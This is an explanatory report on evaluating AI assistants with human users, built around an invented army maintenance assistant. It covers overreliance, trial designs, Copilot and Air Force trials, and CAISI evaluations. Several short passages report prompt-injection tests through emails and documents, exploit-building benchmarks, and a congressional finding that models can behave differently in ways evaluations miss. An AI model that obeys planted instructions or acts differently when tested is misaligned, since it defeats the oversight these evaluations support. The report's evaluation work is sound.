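One reason to test people and the system together is overreliance, accepting a system's answer when it deserves more doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

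Wrong advice doesn't always do this much harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI help made no significant difference to people's accuracy on questions the AI had got wrong, and raised it by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right.

Checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. C4TBH reported that the analysis found editing an AI draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch. People may not notice the lost time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that many clinicians felt less burdened by such drafts even though measured time savings were inconsistent.

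*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why a better AI may speed up work without making it more accurate. Suppose a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error in an AI draft that has one, a repair takes ten minutes, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes later. Further checking is worthwhile until the share of drafts with an undiscovered error falls to 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%. A sensible worker stops there whether the AI started with errors in 10% of drafts or 2%. The better AI saves about eight minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors get through.

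A worker who believes the 10% error rate is only 1% finishes about 12 minutes sooner and lets through ten times as many errors. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people search, and Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, not people.

Skills can also fade. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review suggesting that reliance on AI could gradually reduce doctors' opportunities to practise diagnosis. A two-week trial would not detect a similar loss of skill in mechanics. After six months, testers could take the assistant away for a day and compare its users with mechanics who never had it.

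Finally, people may use a tool for work it was not meant to do. Some civil servants interviewed for the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) either had not read the security guidance or thought it irrelevant to their role. No interviewee mentioned a forbidden use, but staff might not admit one to their own department. Testers of the maintenance assistant should look at what mechanics type, since mechanics who find it reliable on torque values may also ask it whether a vehicle is safe to drive.

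### What the defence manual asks testers to measure

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, but its list of human-machine measures suits the maintenance assistant well. It asks testers to evaluate:

- the tasks the system and its user share, and what might prevent them from succeeding
- usability, including the interface
- accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload
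- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected range of performance
- confidence between user and system
- users' ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it
- the instructions and resources that users receive
- the effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team

Two of these measures need care. The manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a system could score well and still exhaust its user, though the manual calls elsewhere for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Confidence is a doubtful goal by itself, because the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had too much of it. A more useful measure is whether mechanics trust right answers more than wrong ones.

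The manual requires a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming but doesn't prescribe a trial design or a pass mark.

### Three trial designs

In a before-and-after trial, the same people work without the tool and then with it. Such a trial is cheap, but people may do better with the tool only because they have practised or because the second set of tasks is easier.

In a trial with randomised groups, evaluators pick at random which mechanics get the tool. Both groups have the same amount of practice, so practice can't explain a difference between them. But mechanics differ greatly in skill, and in a small trial most of the fast ones may end up in the same group.

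In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without the tool, and chance decides which comes first. Each mechanic is compared with himself or herself, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Let *P* be the variance between mechanics' average repair times, and *R* the variance of one mechanic's times around his or her own average. With *N* mechanics in total and one task per condition, the standard errors of the estimated time saving are:

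- two equal randomised groups: √(4(*P* + *R*) / *N*)
- crossover: √(2*R* / *N*)

Suppose the standard deviation is 12 minutes between mechanics and 9 minutes within one mechanic's work. With 24 mechanics, the standard error is 6.1 minutes for randomised groups and 2.6 minutes for a crossover. The randomised groups would need about 133 mechanics to match the crossover's standard error.

A crossover design works badly when the first period changes how people work in the second. A mechanic who learns a torque value from the assistant in the first period will still know it when working without the assistant in the second. Testers can reduce this problem by using different tasks in each period, but they need separate groups to measure long-term effects such as lost skill.

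### A crossover with planted errors

For the invented maintenance assistant, testers could recruit 24 mechanics and prepare two matched sets of eight repairs on training vehicles that nobody will drive. Each mechanic would do one set with the assistant and the other with the manuals alone. The testers would randomly choose which set each mechanic does first and which set they do with the assistant.

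In each set, the testers replace two of the assistant's eight answers with prepared wrong ones. One gives a torque value from a withdrawn edition, and the other omits a warning to release hydraulic pressure. Mechanics know, as they would in service, that answers may be wrong, but not how many or which. An instructor steps in before anyone does something dangerous.

| Measure | How to record it | Mistake it prevents |
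|---|---|---|
| Task quality | An inspector who doesn't know which method the mechanic used checks each repair | Counting fast but faulty work as a success |
| Time | From receiving the task to handing over the vehicle, including checks and rework | Ignoring time spent on checking |
| Share of errors caught | Count planted errors that mechanics reject, and correct answers that they wrongly reject | Rewarding mechanics who distrust everything |
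| Workload | Mechanics rate effort and strain on a standard questionnaire, such as NASA's Task Load Index | Overlooking a gain that people can't sustain |

Lijo combines time and quality by calculating a break-even point. If the assistant saves 18 minutes per repair but adds three faulty repairs per 100, it saves time overall only if a faulty repair wastes less than 18 / 0.03, or 600, minutes. A crooked bracket might waste less time than that, but a loose wheel would not.

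The 24 mechanics encounter 48 planted errors in total. If they catch 36, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 61% to 85%. The test plan's 98% accuracy threshold for repair instructions was based on the assumption that mechanics catch 90% of errors. If they catch only 75%, the assistant would need to be 99.2% accurate to limit dangerous repairs to two a month.

Even 75% is probably too optimistic, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed more targets as targets became rarer, and in one experiment they missed over half when one item in ten was a target. In the crossover, one answer in four is wrong. If only one in 50 were wrong, it would take 2,400 repairs, or 100 per mechanic, to produce 48 encounters with a wrong answer. A training workshop could get closer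 to realistic conditions by planting an occasional error over several months.

### Two British trials of the same product

British civil servants tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. That average came from a survey near the end of the trial, in which 7,115 respondents chose a range of minutes. Analysts used the middle of each range and counted the highest range as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody timed the work or scored its quality.

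Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't respond saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 people would be about 9 minutes. The true average may well be higher, but the survey isn't enough to establish that.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same experiment with 1,000 licences and ran its own evaluation. It collected 300 usable diaries, in which staff estimated how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. Analysts then subtracted time spent on outputs nobody used and on tasks staff did only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours.

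The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Excel data analysis | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
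| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and more accurately. They made slides faster but much less accurately, so a survey that measured only time saved would make this look like a success. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although people who kept diaries had reported saving time.

Eleven people are far too few for precise estimates, and Copilot was not randomly assigned, so differences in skill might explain some of the results. The department treats the results as supplementary evidence, but they reveal a possible problem that more survey responses would not have uncovered. A crossover trial with 50 staff would have been much more informative than either trial and would have cost little compared with 20,000 licences.

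A more recent evaluation, from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), used regression to estimate that the product saved 19 minutes a day. The six-month trial involved 3,549 staff and left out frontline workers such as those in job centres, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026).

### Air Force experiments with battle plans

The US Air Force tests AI planning tools in two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The tools help battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces, choose courses of action. Some of the tools may not be language models.

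In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers handled a simulated combat scenario without the tools, then "similar but not identical" scenarios with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it was without the tools, and that the software made about as many errors as people did. Practice or easier scenarios could explain part of the gain in speed, but probably not all of it, because it was so large.

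In the second, that summer, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quoted Major General Robert Claude warning that not all the machine plans were viable. Their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* nevertheless described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. In one case, 70% of recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

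In the third, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. The best tool took under a minute, and 97% of its courses of action were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

These numbers compare machines with people, so they don't measure how well people plan with a machine's help. The 97% is also the figure for the best of several tools, whose developers had tidied the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings beforehand. The experiment's director told Breaking Defense that organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and that none of the six industry tools was ready for operational use. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the result gives little assurance that the earlier sensor errors have gone.

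A larger experiment in May 2026 combined tools for three stages of planning. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the director saw faster decisions as an initial trend, while analysis continued. Another DASH in July compared runs with and without the tools and collected data on operators' workload. This is closer to a test of the human-machine team, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures.

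### Does human review make model errors tolerable?

After the second experiment, Major General Claude said that a human would have to stay in the loop to make sure all the plans were viable. Many organisations go further and assume that model errors are tolerable because a human checks every output. This holds only if people actually check everything, recognise the errors, stay alert when errors are rare, and let through too few to do serious harm.

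People may be unable to check everything a system produces. In the second DASH experiment, two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. At one minute per solution, a reviewer would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. A commander could review a shortlist instead, but then nobody would have checked how the software chose it.

People who review an output often miss its errors. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each faulty draft, so only 25% to 35% caught it, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, according to epocrates' *AI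 tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Doctors may be more careful with real patients, but they would have to be much more careful to catch nearly every error.

Software developers have similar trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no obvious fault. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular mistake. Mechanics could do the same if they only follow their rule of opening the cited page. In the earlier 200-question test, most of the assistant's errors were accurate quotations from the wrong page, so opening that page would seem to confirm the wrong torque value unless the mechanic also checked the edition and vehicle type.

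However, some evidence suggests that experts don't always defer to a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where physicians' notes showed no detectable sign that they had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. The finding doesn't measure how many errors experts catch.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking a more accurate system can take more effort, because staying alert gets harder as errors become rarer. Suppose an update reduces the assistant's error rate from 10% to 2%, but mechanics become less watchful and catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. The share of all answers that are wrong and go uncaught then falls only from 2% to 1.2%.

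Whether the remaining errors are tolerable depends on the task. If the assistant just met its 98% threshold and mechanics caught 30% of its wrong repair instructions, roughly the physicians' rate, 14 wrong instructions a month would reach vehicles. That is seven times as many as the commander will tolerate, whereas 14 awkward sentences in routine letters would hardly matter.

Making the assistant's answers easier to check should help more than reminding people to be careful. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and the system's explanations don't reliably solve the problem. The assistant could automatically block pages from withdrawn editions and display the vehicle type beside each figure. For wheel nuts and brakes, a second mechanic could look up the value without seeing the assistant's answer.

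Adding reviewers who all see the same answer helps only if the right rule is used to combine their judgements. If each of three reviewers independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. If any one objection is enough to stop the repair, the three together miss only 22%, but they will also stop more correct repairs.

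## Reporting results to the people who decide

The maintenance commander will not have watched the tests and may have half an hour to read about them. The test report has to give the commander enough information to decide whether to approve the assistant for all its stated tasks, restrict it to some of them, delay it until the supplier fixes a fault, or reject it. It also has to arrive before the commander decides, because even a thorough report is little use afterwards. In its latest annual report, DOT&E calls for assessments that are "contextually relevant and time-phased" to inform decisions.

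A single score isn't enough either, because each use has its own threshold. The commander needs a report that contains:

1. The exact version of the model, instructions, document search, filters and manuals, with settings such as temperature. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the workshops have the system that the testers used.
2. The intended use, including what users must not do with the system.
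3. The conditions that the test covered and those it left out.
4. The scoring method and how often it makes mistakes.
5. An estimate with an interval for each use, next to the threshold that the commander set beforehand.
6. The worst failures, with an example of each.
7. Any departures from the test plan.
8. The remaining risk, in terms of the job, such as the number of wrong instructions likely to reach vehicles each month.

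A report should disclose any departure from the test plan, though testers may be tempted to leave it out. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 repair questions correctly. After seeing the answers, the testers decide that ten of the 20 it got wrong were unfair, and drop them. The score rises from 80% to 89% (80 out of 90). Some of the ten may have been unfair, so the report should give both scores and the reason for dropping each question.

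A half-page report on the invented assistant might look like this. It combines figures from earlier examples as if they all described the same version.

| Part of the report | Maintenance assistant |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Allow part numbers only, once questions with no valid answer have also passed |
| System | Model, instructions, search, filters and manuals as listed in the attached record; no changes during the test |
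| Intended use | Mechanics and supervisors in one brigade's workshops; no fault diagnosis or decisions on whether a vehicle is safe |
| Tested | 400 new questions, three runs each, in 16 of the 1,024 combinations of conditions |
| Not tested | Three quarters of the three-way combinations; other brigades; long-term loss of skill |
| Scoring | A program matched part numbers; experts scored all 300 repair answers, but nobody measured the experts' error rate |
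| Part numbers | 95% correct (interval 89% to 98%); threshold 90% |
| Repair instructions | 80% correct (interval 71% to 87%); threshold 98% |
| Checks by users | 24 mechanics caught 36 of 48 planted errors, or 75% (interval 61% to 85%) |
| Worst failure | The assistant gave 300 newton metres for a front hub nut that needs 400; one of 60 dangerous answers in 300 red-team attempts |
| Departure from plan | Experts have not yet scored the report summaries or the questions with no valid answer |
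| Remaining risk | A wrong part number usually means a two-day delay, but the wrong brake hose could injure someone |

The repair result is easy to act on because even the top of its interval is 11 points below the threshold. With 1,000 repair questions a month, the assistant would give 200 wrong answers. Mechanics would fail to notice about 50 of them, and the commander accepts no more than two unnoticed errors a month.

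The part-number result is less clear. The score passes, but the interval starts just below 90%, so the test hasn't quite ruled out a true accuracy below the threshold. The commander could ask for more test questions, or accept the uncertainty because mechanics usually notice a part that doesn't fit. The report should leave that choice to the commander rather than call the result a plain pass.

### What NIST's draft asks for

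American evaluators have some official guidance on reporting in NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that CAISI released in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI updates included no final version of the draft.

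The draft first covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, then running the tests, and finally analysing and reporting the results. This last part has three practices:

- Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. It separates variation between runs from variation between questions, and warns that the calculated uncertainty may leave out other influences, such as the format of the prompt.
- Practice 3.2 covers sharing details and data. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the totals, and describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.
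- Practice 3.3 asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

Results for individual questions would help the maintenance commander's staff. The results might show that most of the wrong torque values came from withdrawn manuals, which the army could remove from the collection.

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the public criticisms come from people who posted their own. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* mainly criticises benchmark evaluations for concentrating on average accuracy. Two assistants that each get 5% of answers wrong would score the same, even if one misquotes part numbers and the other omits brake warnings. The researchers want reports to include the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. The draft mentions worst-case behaviour, but as an emerging practice for setting evaluation objectives.

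They also want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging safety. When they read transcripts from a simulation of airline and retail customer service, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which the final scores would not have shown.

They also suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Whether it is good enough to assist depends on how many of its errors the person catches, so a report should give a measured catch rate, as the specimen does.

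The Box Commons (2026), a little-known organisation, asks NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* to consider readers without technical training and the use of results for certification. Newer guidance doesn't fill this gap. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for running evaluations, but they don't cover how to interpret the results.

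### The operational test director's form

DOT&E has written for non-technical readers for decades. In recent years, it has typically begun each system's entry in its annual report by describing the system and its mission, then stated whether testing was adequate, judged effectiveness, suitability and survivability, and ended with recommendations. Because test adequacy comes before the judgements, readers know how far to trust them. An entry on the maintenance assistant might state that testing was adequate for part numbers but not for report summaries, that the assistant is not effective for repair instructions, and that the programme should block withdrawn manuals and test again.

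The report for fiscal 2025 does not appear to evaluate a language model. None of the 38 titles under its department-wide and Army programmes mentions one, although an entry's text could mention a model inside a larger system. The office covers administrative software, including health records and Army pay, so a future edition could reasonably include a widely used language model.

### A CAISI evaluation checked against the list

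CAISI publishes much more about language models. It began a series on Chinese models with DeepSeek in September 2025 and evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking that November. A later evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newest model on NIST's list is GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in August 2026. CAISI's 21-page report on the previous model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is detailed enough to check against the list above.

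CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is strongest on versions and settings. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, and CAISI ran it on its own servers. The report states that CAISI used a version with eight bits per weight, followed the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores as a check. It also discloses that mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai.

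| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported faults in software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Build attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer hard science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

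GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Leaked questions could explain part of the difference, but the tasks on the two tests also differ. Z.ai placed its model, GLM-5.2, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

A buyer could easily misread the margins of error. The table of scores doesn't define its "±" figures, which appear to be standard errors, so a 95% margin would be about twice as wide. GPT-5.5's perfect score on a set of 30 mathematics problems is listed with a margin of ±0.0, although 30 correct answers can't rule out an accuracy of 91% on similar problems.

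CAISI also combines results from 15 benchmarks into a single score. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a task would have a 91% chance if its score rose by 400. GLM-5.2 scores similarly to GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. But the method relies on the assumption that a single ability explains success on every task, and two models with the same score can differ on the task a buyer cares about.

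Test settings can affect the comparison too. To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI tested them with their system-level safeguards switched off. Buyers get the public versions, which may refuse some of the same tasks.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build an attack step by step. Language models graded the answers to the malicious requests, and CAISI's report doesn't give the graders' error rate or print examples of bad answers. It also doesn't state thresholds or list departures from a plan, perhaps because CAISI wasn't advising on a particular purchase.

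An agency that wants a model to write software could conclude that GLM-5.2 is weaker than the leading American models and that its refusals are poor protection against misuse, especially since anyone with the weights can remove them.

The maintenance commander would learn much less, because no test measures whether the model can answer from repair manuals. The most relevant tests cover instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 public attacks ever made GLM-5.2 carry out an attacker's task. An automated search for new attacks was a harder test, but it covered only one task and one way of delivering the attack.

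Even a careful report can lead to sweeping claims. When NIST released its evaluation of DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation did find security weaknesses in those models, but tests of a few models can't show that relying on foreign AI in general is dangerous.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) qualifies its main claim better. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access, and they note that the simulation had no active defenders. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 2% to 40%.

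The same assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the earlier report, and doesn't explain the change. A buyer comparing scores from the two reports could mistake a difference in testing for a difference between models.

### Assurance cases

A commander may receive a security authorisation, a test report and a study of mechanics from three different offices, with nothing to show how they fit together. An assurance case is a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from CDAO, proposes using such cases across the Department of Defense.

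The top-level claim in the case is that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each needs and who will review it. They then test and improve the system until stakeholders accept the case. Developers must keep the case up to date after the system is fielded.

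For the maintenance assistant's use on repairs, part of the case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the correct page | Correct page for 150 of 200 questions in an earlier test | No |
| At least 98% of repair instructions are correct | 80% correct on 100 questions | No |
| Mechanics catch nine in ten wrong instructions | 36 of 48 planted errors caught | No |
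| The network is suitable for sensitive maintenance data | Security authorisation | Yes |
| Someone will monitor the answers in service | None | Unknown |

The table clearly shows that the security authorisation supports only one claim and that nobody has arranged monitoring. It can also reveal problems that two offices both miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts while security testers look only for familiar software flaws, so neither notices that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously.

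The framework sets no required level of performance or risk. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant people are confident enough in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it, so a weak case could pass if the reviewers are easily satisfied. Developers also write the case to show that a claim is true, which encourages them to look for supporting evidence. An independent reviewer whose job is to find evidence against each claim would reduce both problems.

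Confidence in the whole case is usually lower than confidence in each of its parts. If a case depends on five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

### Secrecy and publication

An adversary could exploit a complete test report, for instance by copying a planted sentence that had made the assistant leave out a brake fault. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them for later tests. For an assistant that summarises intelligence, even the failure rate under certain conditions might be worth hiding, because it would show an enemy when the summaries were least reliable.

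An adversary gains little, however, from learning how often the assistant makes accidental errors. Knowing that it gets 20% of repair questions wrong doesn't make the errors more frequent. The figure would be very useful to another brigade that is considering the same assistant.

When results are secret, other agencies may repeat the same tests or buy the model without testing it. Secrecy also prevents legislators from judging whether a programme works or whether cuts to testing have done harm. Officials may be tempted to classify a result because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell when this has happened. The department left the number of conversations in the military medicine pilot out of its release, though that number would have been almost no help to an attacker.

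One partial solution is to publish the scores and keep the questions secret. CAISI does this with PortBench and with its questions about dangerous biology, and NIST's AI Technology Evaluation takes a similar approach. Outsiders still have to trust that the secret questions are fair.

In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models with a public text of nearly 50 pages and a classified annex. The public text contains five findings, including that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Readers without a clearance can follow the argument but can't tell how much support the annex adds. A test report with a classified annex should state which of its conclusions depend on classified evidence.

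Agencies can also share results without publishing them. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to support evaluations when the General Services Administration, which buys for civil agencies, procures models for its USAi service. CAISI's remit covers unclassified evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, also lists coordinating with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on evaluations among the centre's tasks.

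For most office and workshop uses, the department could publish the system version, intended use, number of questions, scores and uncertainty intervals, and put the test questions and working attacks in a restricted annex. It could publish a description of each attack once the supplier had fixed the weakness. Where even the scores would help an enemy, the oversight committees and any agency considering the same system should still get the full report.

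## How long a result lasts: testing after updates and in service

The scores in the specimen report come from tests of one version of the maintenance assistant. If the supplier replaces the model a month later, the commander has to decide whether the 95% score on part numbers is still any guide to the assistant's accuracy.

Evidence about the old version supports a claim about the new one if testers have good reason to think the change can't affect what they measured, or have compared the two versions directly and found little difference. Programmers can often trace which parts of an ordinary program a change affects and retest only those, but nobody can do this for a new language model, because any answer may depend on any of its weights. Changes to other parts of the assistant are easier to reason about.

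| What changes | What the old results still support | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including a compressed copy | Very little | Full: all questions, and a new trial with mechanics if the answers read differently |
| Instructions to the model | Very little, since they affect every answer | Full set of questions |
| Document store | Scores on unchanged manuals, if the search still finds them | Partial: the new manual, plus a sample from the others |
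| Filters | Accuracy of answers that the filters let through | Partial: legitimate requests near the limit, and requests it should block |
| Users | Accuracy on the same wording | Partial: questions the new users write, and how many errors they catch |
| Tasks | Scores on the old tasks | Full for the new task |

Adding a crane manual can make answers about trucks worse if it uses the same part names and the search starts returning its pages for truck questions. So after a change to the documents, testers should also ask a few questions about manuals that haven't changed. If several parts of the system change at once, a full retest is safer, because the changes may interact.

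Testers can also give results from an older version of a model partial weight. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, describe Bayesian methods that speed up weapons testing by combining results from contractors, simulations, and developmental and operational tests. A similar method could combine results from successive versions of a model. Suppose the old version answered 480 of 500 questions correctly and the new one has answered 90 of 100. If each old answer counts as a fifth of a new one, the combined estimate is (96 + 90) / 200, or 93%. The weight is a guess about how alike the versions are, and if the update made the model worse, the old results will hide part of the decline.

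### Comparing two versions

Suppose testers put the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions of a model. The new version gets 40 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong, so the change in accuracy is −1.0 percentage point. The standard error of this change is √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*, where *g* is the number of questions newly right, *l* the number newly wrong and *n* the total. Here it is 0.84 points, which gives a 95% interval of −2.6 to +0.6 points.

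Testing both versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If they had scored 90% and 89% on two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval for the change in score would have run from −3.7 to +1.7 percentage points.

The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the versions are equally good, because the interval also includes losses of more than 2 points. With only 100 questions, 4 lost and 3 gained, the interval would run from −6.2 to +4.2, and the difference would again not be significant. If a programme counted "no significant difference" as a pass, a smaller test would be easier to pass.

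A better rule is for the commander to decide beforehand how large a loss is tolerable, and to accept the new version only if the interval excludes a loss that large or larger. With a limit of 2 points, this version fails. If it kept losing and gaining correct answers at the same rates, the test would need about 2,700 questions to show that the loss was under 2 points.

Small losses can also add up. Five updates that each lower the score by 1.5 points would all be within the limit, but together they would lower it by 7.5. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one the commander originally approved, as well as with the one before it. The original thresholds still apply, because a version can perform as well as an earlier one and still not be good enough.

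Some of the 70 changed results may not be caused by the update. On average, two runs of the same version disagree on a proportion 2*W* of the questions, where *W* is the variance within questions. In the earlier example *W* was 0.04, so two runs of an unchanged assistant would differ on about 80 questions in 1,000. The interval already allows for this variation, but some of the 40 questions listed as lost may have changed by chance. Testers should run all 70 questions several more times on both versions to find out which changes are real.

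Experts should then read the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version really does get wrong. Getting ten part numbers wrong might be acceptable if the new version also corrects ten of the old version's errors, but getting a brake torque wrong isn't.

### Automated retesting

A test harness is software that runs tests and records the results automatically. For the maintenance assistant, it could work like this:

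1. Record the version and settings of every part of the system.
2. Send the stored questions to the old and new versions, several times each.
3. Score part numbers by exact match and use a judge model for a first check of longer answers.
4. Compare the results for each task with the commander's thresholds and the permitted loss.
5. Send the changed answers, and a sample of the unchanged ones, to experts.

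The Acquisition Innovation Research Center worked on a test harness for DOT&E. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a general framework, requirements and a simple prototype, which the team applied to two cases. The first was software that classifies radio signals. The team found it fairly straightforward to build a harness for standard models like these, because open-source tools already provide much of what is needed.

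The language-model case produced much less automation. The team surveyed academic and industry methods, then drew up a framework of the tasks a language model can perform and the characteristics that testers should evaluate. It also released training material for some of the tasks, but it did not produce a working system that retests a language model after an update. Freeman and colleagues say that such a system needs more research on measures, test data and how to balance results when tasks have competing objectives. The maintenance assistant has competing objectives, because an update might make it answer more repair questions correctly but also invent more figures when the manual gives none.

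The team also recommends dashboards that show a model's performance on defence tasks beside a broader evaluation. These would help a commander whose supplier announces a better model, because the new model may well be better on average but worse at a particular task, such as reading torque tables.

### Why a fixed retest set wears out

A harness lets testers ask the same questions after every update with little effort, but the results become less informative each time, as developers fix the failures they see and suppliers receive the questions. Freeman and colleagues recommend keeping a private set of questions for each task and using it for nothing else.

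Using the same test to choose between versions also makes it less reliable, even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a contractor tries ten versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 400 questions. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 92.3% by luck. Its score on new questions will probably fall back to about 90%.

The questions can go out of date as well. A new edition of a manual may change a torque value, leaving the old figure in the answer key. Mechanics may start asking about vehicles that didn't exist when the experts wrote the test.

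The independent test set should therefore grow. For each update, the testers could keep 300 of the 400 maintenance questions for comparison with earlier versions, and add 100 from new manuals and a random sample of recent workshop questions. They would give the 100 retired questions to the developers to learn from. They would also keep a separate reserve of questions unused until a major decision, such as whether to allow repair instructions.

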